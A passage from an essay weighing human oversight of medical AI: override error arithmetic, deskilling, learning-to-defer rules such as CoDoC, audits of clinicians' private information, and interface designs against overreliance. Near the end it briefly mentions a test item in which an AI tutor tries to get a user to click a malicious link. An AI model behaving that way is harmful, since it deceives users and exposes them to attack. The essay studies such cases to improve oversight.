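A reader's comment under Prasad's essay gives a more direct reason to doubt the trials. In a written case, someone has already checked the facts, so the doctor has no false information to correct. Real records contain old mistakes, repeated in later notes. The commenter cites a 2025 experiment in which models repeated or elaborated on a planted false detail in 50% to 82% of their outputs. Current models may do better, but the trials in the table could not detect this weakness or the benefit of a doctor who corrects the record.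 They also gave doctors no chance to discover something by examining the patient, as Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter.

### What must the human catch?

Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. For example, a doctor who reviews 10,000 recommendations at that accuracy, corrects half of the machine's errors, and wrongly rejects 1% of its correct advice would fix 5 errors and introduce about 100.

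| Machine's accuracy | Machine errors | Errors corrected | Correct advice wrongly rejected | Harmful share of these overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 100 | 95% |

The doctor is equally careful in every row. The overrides get worse only because there are fewer errors left to correct.

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, though. The doctor reduces total harm when

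errors corrected × harm per machine error > correct advice rejected × harm per doctor's error

At 90% accuracy, the doctor is worth having even if the errors they correct are only a fifth as harmful as the ones they introduce. At 99%, the corrected errors must be about twice as harmful, and at 99.9%, about 20 times. That is possible if the doctor stops fatal overdoses and a wrong rejection leads to an extra blood test. But assuming that the doctor wrongly rejects only 1% of the machine's correct answers is generous, since the radiologists in the knee study ended up wrong in about 20% of the cases the machine got right. At that rate, the corrected errors would have to be about 4, 40 and 400 times as harmful at the three accuracy levels.

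The doctor's value also depends on whether people notice the worst errors. In Festor and colleagues' study, intensive-care doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses, which were extreme. A missed cancer can be just as deadly, yet mammogram readers in Chen's study overlooked more of the cancers the tool had missed when they used it than when they read without it. Severe errors are therefore a stronger argument for human review of drug doses than of scans.

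The little evidence on severity from real patients favours the AI. In Zeltzer and colleagues' study, reviewers judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' decisions. But the study's 461 visits are too few to reveal rare disasters. An error that occurs once in 1,000 visits has a 63% chance of not appearing in a sample that size.

### When one fault repeats everywhere

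A fault in shared software can affect far more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because many hospitals may use the same software. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each treat 100 patients with the same condition. Doctors working independently get 5% of the cases wrong, so their total will rarely be far from 5,000 errors. The software makes no errors unless an update introduces a fault, which has a 4% chance of happening and makes it mistreat every patient. It averages 4,000 errors, fewer than the doctors, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000.

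A health service might reasonably prefer the doctors here, even though they do worse on average. But a large shared fault is easier to spot than 5,000 scattered mistakes, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once. The number of patients harmed depends on how soon somebody notices the fault.

This gives human judgment a value that the trials don't measure. In the trials, catching an error counts as one correct decision, but a doctor who reports a shared fault can protect patients at the other 999 hospitals. Allegheny's call workers were able to partly make up for faulty scores because they had another source of information about the family. Doctors who see only the machine's summary of a patient would be less likely to notice a fault. A hospital could also look for shared faults by having doctors independently judge a random sample of cases, so the risk does not by itself justify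 involving a doctor in every decision.

Conditions can also change after a system has been shown to work, such as when a new disease appears or a laboratory changes how it reports results. The trials in the table use a fixed set of cases, so they can't show how well doctors or the system would cope with such changes. Doctors don't always notice them. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments kept treating two identical groups of patients differently even after seeing the results. Emanuel concedes that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline.

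### Losing the skill to disagree

Those doctors would have to keep up skills that they seldom used. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish colonoscopy centres, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021 the centres began using AI to help find polyps, but endoscopists still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

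The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, so inexperience can't explain the decline. But the study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have differed between the two periods. It also did not test what endoscopists do when the AI is running and misses something. If the loss of skill is real, they will make fewer correct judgments of their own in those cases, and being more willing to disagree with the AI can't make up for that.

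Emanuel and colleagues treat deskilling as a reason to expect AI's lead over doctors to grow. Deskilling also makes removing the human harder to reverse, since a hospital whose doctors have stopped diagnosing will have trouble recognising or replacing a failing system. Today's trials give little idea of how serious this would be, because most of the doctors in them learned to diagnose without AI. Later generations of doctors may have less to add. Regular practice without AI might preserve the skill, but if AI diagnoses more accurately, the patients in those practice cases would get worse care.

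## When should the machine hand the case to the human?

A hospital can let the machine decide some cases and pass the rest to a doctor. This is called deferral, and the system gives no answer of its own on the deferred cases. It is a middle option between having a doctor review every recommendation and letting the machine work alone.

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) favours deferral because people tend to rely too much on a machine's opinion when it is wrong. A doctor who decides a deferred case sees no machine advice that could sway them from a correct judgment. But the system decides the other cases alone, so when the doctor would be right and the machine wrong, the decision is correct only if the system defers. The retention rate is therefore the share of those cases that the system defers, and the uptake rate is the share it keeps of the cases where the machine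 is right and the doctor would be wrong. Both rates depend on the deferral rule, not on the doctor's willingness to disagree with the machine.

### From a confidence threshold to learning to defer

The simplest rule uses the machine's confidence. Many diagnostic systems give each case a score between 0 (certainly healthy) and 1 (certainly ill). A hospital could accept the machine's answer when the score is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and send the rest to a doctor. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace this approach to work by Chow in 1970. Its usual form sets a fixed penalty for handing a case to the doctor. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%.

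*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows that a fixed penalty for deferring to the human makes sense only if the human does equally well on every kind of case. Suppose a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed learning to defer, in which developers choose the deferral rule by how well the machine and the human do together.

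### The ideal rule

Suppose that all errors cost the same and the doctor's time is free. Take all the cases that look the same to the machine because they share the same inputs, x. Let m(x) be the chance that the machine's best answer is right for such a case, and h(x) the chance that the doctor's answer is right. If the machine decides, the chance of an error is 1 − m(x). If it defers, the chance is 1 − h(x). Deferring is better when the second number is smaller, so the rule is:

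defer when h(x) > m(x)

The choice for one set of inputs doesn't affect any other, so following the rule for every x gives the fewest errors overall of any rule based on the same inputs. Mozannar and Sontag prove this result.

Here is the rule applied to three invented kinds of skin lesion, alongside a simple threshold that hands the case to the human whenever the machine's confidence is below 80%.

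| Lesion | Machine right | Doctor right | 80% threshold | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 95% | 88% | Machine decides | Machine decides |
| Lesion partly hidden by hair | 85% | 95% | Machine decides | Defer |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 60% | 55% | Defer | Machine decides |

With 100 lesions of each kind, the machine alone would get 240 right and the doctor alone 238. The threshold would get only 235 right because it sends the possible melanomas to the doctor, who is worse at them than the machine, and leaves the hidden lesions to the machine, although the doctor is better at those. The ideal rule would get 250 right.

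Doctors do well on the lesions hidden by hair because they can part the hair. Only they can see what is underneath, but the machine can defer correctly without that information if it has past cases showing that doctors do well when hair covers part of the image.

The rule changes when accuracy isn't the only concern. If a doctor's review costs c, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the system should defer when h(x) − m(x) > c. If the doctor has time for only 50 cases, the system should send the 50 with the largest h(x) − m(x). If a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, it should compare expected harm instead of chances of being right. The same comparison works for other pairs, such as human and AI raters.

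### How a system learns the rule

Developers have to estimate both probabilities from past cases that record the inputs, the correct answer and the human's answer. One method trains a model to make the diagnosis and another to predict when the human will be right, and then compares their outputs. Mozannar and Sontag use a single model that treats deferral as one more possible answer. The model gives a probability to each answer and to deferral, adding up to 1, and training reduces this loss:

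loss = −log p(correct answer) − R × log p(defer)

R is 1 if the human got the case right and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore lower when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer and, if the human was right, to deferral.

This loss is lowest when the probability of each answer is proportional to the chance that it is correct, and the probability of deferral is proportional, by the same factor, to h(x). For the lesions partly hidden by hair, these values are 0.85 for the likelier diagnosis, 0.15 for the other and 0.95 for deferral. Dividing each by their sum gives 44%, 8% and 49%, so the system defers. For the possible melanomas without pigment, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55 become 39%, 26% and 35%, so the system gives its own answer.

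Training the two parts together also lets a limited model concentrate on the cases that people find hard. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five categories and guessed on the others. With only 2,000 training images, their system and the expert together classified 70.1% of images correctly, compared with 62.3% for the method with two separate models. Gupta (2020) reports in *Research summary* that Bryan Wilder, Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar found at most modest improvements from joint training in deeper models, but that its advantage grew when some errors were more serious than others.

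### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain a diagnostic system, because they buy it as a finished product and regulators require it to stay unchanged. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from researchers at Google and DeepMind, adds a deferral rule to such a system without retraining it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and its tests, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

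*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC needs only three things for each past case: the machine's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It never uses the image. From these records, it estimates how the accuracy of the machine and the clinician varies with the score. It then calculates the clinician's advantage at every score, based on a setting for how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms. Wherever that advantage is positive, it defers to the clinician. In practice, the machine decides when its score is very low or very high, and the clinician decides in between.

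This resembles the two thresholds described earlier, but CoDoC places them where the clinician starts to do better. It also smooths its estimates, because with few past cases many thresholds fit the data equally well. Smoothing gave better results than a direct search for the best thresholds on the smallest dataset, but made almost no difference on large ones.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret every mammogram and a third may arbitrate. Dvijotham and colleagues combined the machine's scores with the opinions readers had recorded at the time.

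| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to reduce false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

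The strongest result is in the last row. CoDoC did slightly better than two readers on both measures and needed 0.7 human readings per woman instead of 2.1. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the figures in the table work out to about 20%.

The other settings involve trade-offs that Dvijotham and colleagues play down. When CoDoC deferred to two readers and was set to find more cancers, it would have found about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women than the readers did, and recalled about 10 more healthy women. They count the specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) as no worse, because their test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. They also describe CoDoC with one reader as more accurate than two readers, with 15% of one reader's workload, but that version found 64.4% of cancers, while the two readers found 67.6%.

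In a smaller American dataset, the machine was much weaker than the radiologists. It found 86.7% of cancers and cleared 70.0% of healthy women, while the radiologists found 96.7% and cleared 84.5%. CoDoC still cleared 90.9% of healthy women without missing more cancers, and it reduced the number of readings by 53%. A machine that is worse overall can help if its answers are reliable within some range of scores. However, the test set contained only about 30 women with cancer, too few to measure the share of cancers found with any precision.

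CoDoC's third application was tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, where it decided whether a machine or a radiologist should judge if a chest X-ray called for a further test. All five commercial systems in the study were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC improved three of them but not the two strongest. To test whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test data, which an ordinary evaluation would not permit. This still gave almost no improvement, so for these two systems the score alone didn't identify cases on which the radiologists would do better.

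All these tests were simulations with old records, and nobody had used CoDoC to treat patients. The results assume that clinicians would have given the same opinions on deferred cases as they had in ordinary work.

### Newer systems

Some later work applies the same idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 study of liver scarring, reports that the model was better at recognising early scarring, while radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis. A rule that chose between them cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

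*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) lets the system pass a case to a human with advice when advice is likely to help, as well as decide alone or pass the case on without advice. The paper describes itself as the first test of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. CoDoC had already used real readings, but its rule uses the machine's score, not the image. Passing cases on with advice could restore some of the benefit that pure deferral gives up, but it also brings back the risk that wrong advice will mislead a human who would have been right.

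Thresholds that worked on old data may need resetting in a new clinic. In March 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 NHS sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without affecting care. Data from these sites differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold. That system did not use deferral, but a similar shift would move patients into or out of CoDoC's middle range even if their health had not changed.

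### Practical limits

The first difficulty is getting data on where doctors beat the machine. Developers need cases with a reliable diagnosis and an opinion from a doctor who did not help to establish that diagnosis. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to work with few human answers in an experiment on everyday photographs. They trained a model on 5,000 images to predict when people would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the missing human data for 50,000 others. Together, the resulting system and a simulated human were right on 96.3% of images, while the human alone averaged 95.2%. A version that learned when to defer from only the 5,000 images reached 96.0%, so filling in the missing answers added little. The method with two separate models reached 95.1%, no better than the human alone. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the same shortage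 when there are many experts and few examples from each.

Whether deferring helps also depends on the expert. In the hidden-lesion example, deferring to a doctor who is right on 95% of the lesions improves the result, but deferring to one who is right on 80% makes it worse than leaving them to the machine. CoDoC handled differences between experts fairly well in simulation, improving sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose opinions it had not used in training. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), a system for diagnosing the eye disease glaucoma, chooses which available expert should receive each case. This requires some knowledge of each expert's strengths, which makes the shortage of data worse.

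An expert's accuracy may also change when the system takes away the easy cases. In the British test, about 16 in every 1,000 women had cancer. If a system deferred 300 of 1,000 women to the reader, including 12 of the 16 with cancer, the cancer rate among the reader's cases would rise from 16 to 40 per 1,000. The reader might become more alert, recall too many women, or tire faster without simple cases. CoDoC's tests could not detect such effects because the readers had recorded their opinions while seeing the full range of women. Researchers have begun to study these effects. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) examines how a skewed selection of cases affects human judgment, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers experts whose accuracy changes over time.

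The availability of experts also changes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that must account for the queue, since deferring a case has a greater downside when experts are busy. The system also learns from human answers only on the cases it defers, which is a form of the selective-labels problem seen in bail decisions. If a system underestimates doctors' accuracy on some kind of case and stops sending them those cases, it never receives the answers that would correct the mistake.

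A system that defers to a human can be less fair than either the machine or the human alone. In an experiment by Mozannar and Sontag on detecting offensive tweets, harmless tweets were flagged more often if they were in African-American English. The difference was about 23 percentage points for the machine alone and 3 points for a simulated expert, but 45 points when a rule passed each tweet to whichever was more likely to be right. Developers therefore have to check the fairness of the combined system.

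Finally, finding the best combination can be computationally hard. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues consider a simple system in which one straight boundary (a flat surface, when there are many inputs) divides the machine's yes answers from its no answers, and another divides the cases it keeps from those it defers. They prove that even when some pair of boundaries makes no errors, no efficient method can always find a pair that does noticeably better than guessing, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt. Without deferral, it is computationally easy to find a single perfect boundary if one exists.

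The proof uses a human who always answers no. The system then answers yes only when a case lies on the "keep" side of one boundary and on the "yes" side of the other. Computer scientists already knew that finding both boundaries at once is hard. But the result concerns the worst case, and developers can often do well in practice. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues give an exact method for moderately sized problems and a faster approximate one. CoDoC avoids most of the difficulty by leaving the machine unchanged and searching only over its score.

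### When the decisive fact is missing from the inputs

Better data and faster methods would ease these problems, but deferral has a more basic limit that they can't remove, because it depends entirely on the machine's inputs. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical electronic records. The standard treatment is right for 980 of them but dangerous for the other 20, who have a condition missing from the records. The machine recommends the treatment for everyone, so it is right for 98% of patients. Doctors who examine the patients would recognise the condition in 18 of the 20 but wrongly withhold the treatment from 48 of the other 980, so they would be right for 950 patients, or 95%.

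The ideal rule never defers here, because the machine's 98% accuracy exceeds the doctors' 95%. The rule therefore discards all 18 of the doctors' correct judgments about the dangerous cases. The machine's confidence exactly matches how often it is right. More training data of the same kind would not help, because nothing in the records distinguishes the 20 patients from the rest. If Hart's hospital had no record of his patient's dialysis, her case was of this kind.

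Deferring all 1,000 patients would be worse, since it would save 18 and harm 48. It helps to let a doctor or nurse override the machine on a case it has not deferred. If they do so only when they find a specific reason, they could correct up to 18 errors. The hospital gains as long as the corrective overrides outnumber the harmful ones, assuming both kinds of error are equally serious. These overrides are like Meehl's broken leg case, and his doubt about how often people spot real exceptions applies here too.

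### A test for private information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give a way to check whether experts know something about the outcome that the machine's inputs lack. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because experts can have useful private information and still do worse overall by handling the rest of the information badly. The test instead works as follows:

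1. Find pairs of past cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. Count the errors in the experts' decisions on all these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and see how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

Suppose the system has identical inputs for two patients, and a doctor admits the first and sends the second home. The first then needs urgent treatment and the second recovers. Both decisions were right, and swapping them would have made both wrong. If the doctor had used only those inputs, getting both wrong would have been just as likely. One pair could be chance, but if swapping makes the decisions worse across many pairs, the doctors must have used information that the inputs don't contain.

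Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals. The machine was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a sum based on nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. They counted a decision to admit as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a decision to discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within the same period.

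On accuracy alone, the doctors did worse than a simple rule would have. They admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, however, swapping the two patients' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. In the other pairs, the number of errors would have stayed the same because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had used only the nine facts, the two numbers should have been about equal. None of the 1,000 randomly swapped versions did as well as the real decisions.

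The doctors did have extra information, but it affected few patients. Random swapping would produce 44 errors on average in those 44 pairs, and the doctors made 4. They therefore got about 40 more decisions right among 2,000 patients, or two percentage points. Some of their extra information may have been about blood-thinning medication, which makes severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include it, but a doctor can ask the patient about it.

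A positive result shows only that these inputs are incomplete. A system that also had the patient's medication list might capture much of what the doctors knew. The decision could also have influenced the outcome, since a patient in hospital can get urgent treatment more easily than one at home. Alur and colleagues reduce this problem by counting patients who had to come back, and they note that a different specialist usually decides on treatment, but neither removes it completely.

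A negative result can come from too little data. With only 100 pairs from the same hospitals, the evidence fell just short of the usual standard (p = 0.061). The test also works less well for scans and other complex inputs, because near-identical cases are rare. A hospital could instead pair patients to whom its system gave the same prediction, which would test whether the doctors add anything to that particular system.

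### Nurses' worry

On hospital wards, a nurse's sense that something is wrong may carry information the decision-support system lacks. In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on four Mayo Clinic units to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever it changed. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts.

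Nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who didn't know the ratings confirmed 77% of them. The figure was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for the others. Patients' average risk of needing to move to intensive care was 0.15% per day. It was 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a rating of 4. The likelihood ratios were 17.8 and 40.4, so a rating of 4 was about 40 times as common before a transfer as at other times. The paper's discussion wrongly gives the higher figure for all ratings of 3 or more.

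Worried nurses were often right, but these numbers don't show that they knew more than a machine would have. The nurses could see the same vital signs that an automated warning score uses, and the study didn't calculate such a score for the same patients. Their worry may also have helped cause the transfers it predicted, since nurses called a doctor or another clinician in at least 93% of cases when their rating rose to 2 or more. The swapping test could show whether, among patients with the same vital signs, the ones who worried the nurses were more likely to deteriorate.

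*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) infers nurses' concern from their behaviour instead of asking them. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often, so the number of recorded observations may carry information beyond the measurements themselves. The researchers tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead, using records from 63,285 intensive-care patients, 5.4% of whom had one of these outcomes.

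| Model | Share of events predicted | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score from vital signs | 24% | 12% |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both combined | 28% | 26% |

The combined model did best, but the comparison favours it because the researchers fitted it to the data, while the standard score used fixed points and a fixed cut-off. Some of the improvement over the standard score may therefore come from the fitting and not from the nurses' behaviour. A fairer test would fit a model to the vital signs alone and then add their behaviour.

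Wan and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of CONCERN, a warning system that uses such patterns. Patients on wards with the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death than those on other wards, and their hospital stays were 11.2% shorter. The training, the display and the way hospitals introduced the system may all have contributed, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the nurses' concern.

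Recording concern in this way turns some private information into an input that a deferral rule can use. If a machine is confident about a patient but the nurse keeps returning to the bedside, the system could learn to pass the case on. But the number of observations doesn't show why the nurse is worried, and it can't reflect a fact the nurse discovers only after the machine makes its recommendation. In those cases, the nurse still needs a way to override the machine.

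## Which designs protect a correct human judgment?

A nurse who is free to override the system still has to keep her own judgment after seeing its recommendation, and then act on that judgment. Designers influence both steps by choosing when the advice appears, what comes with it, which cases get it and how much work it takes to reject. But a design that helps people keep a correct judgment when the advice is wrong may also make them less likely to accept correct advice when they are wrong, so both the retention rate and the uptake rate matter.

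### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest protection is to have people record their own answer before the advice appears. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image. The other eight saw the output only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

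On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. This four-point gain could easily be chance in a study of this size. When the AI was right, those who decided first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Over all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate (90% and 91%), and the AI alone was right on 94%.

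The evidence that early advice sways people is clearer. The software put a red triangle next to any finding in which its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who decided before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. The software's confidence was almost the same just below and just above the threshold, so the triangle itself probably caused much of the jump.

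The radiologists who decided first revised only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, it must have been right in most of these conflicts. The published figures imply a retention rate of at least 80% and an uptake rate below 10%. These radiologists kept their correct judgments by largely ignoring the AI, and they rated it less useful. Deciding first added no measurable time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

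Deciding first doesn't always make people this rigid. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. An adviser picked at random was right 59% of the time. Teams kept 98% of their correct first answers, and when their first answer was wrong, they adopted 94% of the correct AI answers.

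Those two figures are less impressive than they look. The 98% includes questions on which an adviser agreed with the team, and in about half of all cases the team had either no first answer or little confidence in it, so it had no firm answer to protect. When both advisers gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time. Every team decided before getting advice, so the tournament can't show what effect that order had.

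### Steps that force reflection

A designer can also slow people down. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One showed the AI's suggestion only if the person clicked a button, another asked for the person's own answer first, and the third imposed a 30-second wait. For each photographed meal, the 199 online participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. The simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The figures below show how often participants identified it correctly.

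| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately kept at most 16% (8 out of 49) of the correct judgments it contradicted, while people with forced reflection kept at most 55%. Even with this large improvement, people did much worse on these questions than they would have without AI. On questions where the AI was right, the table implies that accuracy was lower with forced reflection (about 67%) than without it (about 72%), which is why the overall scores are nearly the same. The three versions of forced reflection did not differ significantly, so asking for an answer first was not measurably better than making people wait.

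Participants found the forced designs more complex. Those who trusted the system more, or wanted to use it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by a user survey might therefore pick the less protective version. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier work, where the steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating.

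Asking people reflective questions about a suggestion may avoid some of this trade-off. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people first used an AI's suggestions alone and then with reflective questions added. With the questions, they followed correct suggestions more often and wrong ones less often. Another group received human feedback instead, and its reliance stayed fairly stable, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

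### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let people check the software's reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. For example, a book review might open with praise and end by telling readers not to buy the book. If the software wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise, the person checking it may not read to the end.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this effect with about 100 online participants per condition. On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. The explanation barely changed average accuracy, but it improved decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong. The harm also appeared on questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers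 then tried adding the case for the runner-up answer whenever the AI was unsure. People followed the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

More recent explanations, written by language models, have had better results on one task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct.

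| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The model's explanations helped in both situations, perhaps because a reader can check a verbal argument against the text of the question. On visual puzzles, however, people given a language model's explanation solved 16% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, while people given probabilities solved 38%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

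The LSAT result needs repeating. Each group had only 20 people. Nobody worked unaided, so we don't know how many correct judgments there were to protect. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery from errors and for overall accuracy, which suggests that one was copied by mistake. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation that followed made them more confident but no more accurate.

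Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, reports an experiment in which 200 people guessed professions from short biographies. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers for easy biographies but became less useful as the biographies got harder. This makes them poorly suited to medicine, where people most want help with hard cases. In another experiment, people followed the AI's wrong answers more often as they worked through 50 tasks, even when they split the tasks into ten short sessions with breaks.

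The airline pilots whom Zhang interviewed wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also didn't want to check every recommendation during a complicated decision, such as where to divert a flight. Zhang proposes that the software help with the steps leading up to the decision and hold any recommendation until late in the process. Fact-checking software can go further and show evidence without a verdict, as a later section describes.

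### Several candidate answers

Showing two possible answers might remind people that the machine could be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on 122 questions about science, long texts, facts and deceptive AI behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, since superseded, had low confidence on all of them. Lay raters answered either unaided or with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

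| | Without assistance | With two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The 17.4-point gain where the model was right is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong is not (p = 0.213). In the second row, raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the runner-up was sometimes correct, and in 29% of the cases where they rejected the suggestions.

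The small average gain in the second row includes some losses. The 122 questions came from a set of 191 low-confidence questions, and in that set Xu and colleagues found 15 where neither candidate was right and seeing them apparently misled people. Most raters had answered these correctly without assistance, but most of those who saw the candidates did not. Some of the questions involved humour, while others needed tedious reasoning that people were tempted to skip when they had a ready-made answer. Raters also tended to settle on the first candidate and discount the second, even when the second was right.

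No group saw just one candidate, so the study can't show whether two are better than one. The raters without assistance could also search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, so the study doesn't compare people with AI to people without it.

Xu and colleagues also tested splitting each question into parts and asking people only about the parts the model was unsure of. This made no significant difference, either when the model was right or when it was wrong, and it failed on every test of deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model broke the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to contribute a correct judgment on that.

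### Advice only where it is likely to help

Another approach changes which advice people get but, unlike deferral, leaves every decision to them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested it in a hiring game with 1,083 online participants. Each participant considered 25 applicants and had to hire the good ones and reject the bad ones. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

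The most accurate algorithm possible with this information recommends hiring everyone except type A. It recommends type E because at least half of all type-E applicants are good. But participants would hire the engineers among them anyway, and fewer than half of the others are good. A "complementary" algorithm therefore excludes the engineers from its calculation and recommends rejecting type E.

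| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate algorithm | 76.2% |
| Most accurate algorithm, silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary algorithm | 81.6% |
| Complementary algorithm, silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

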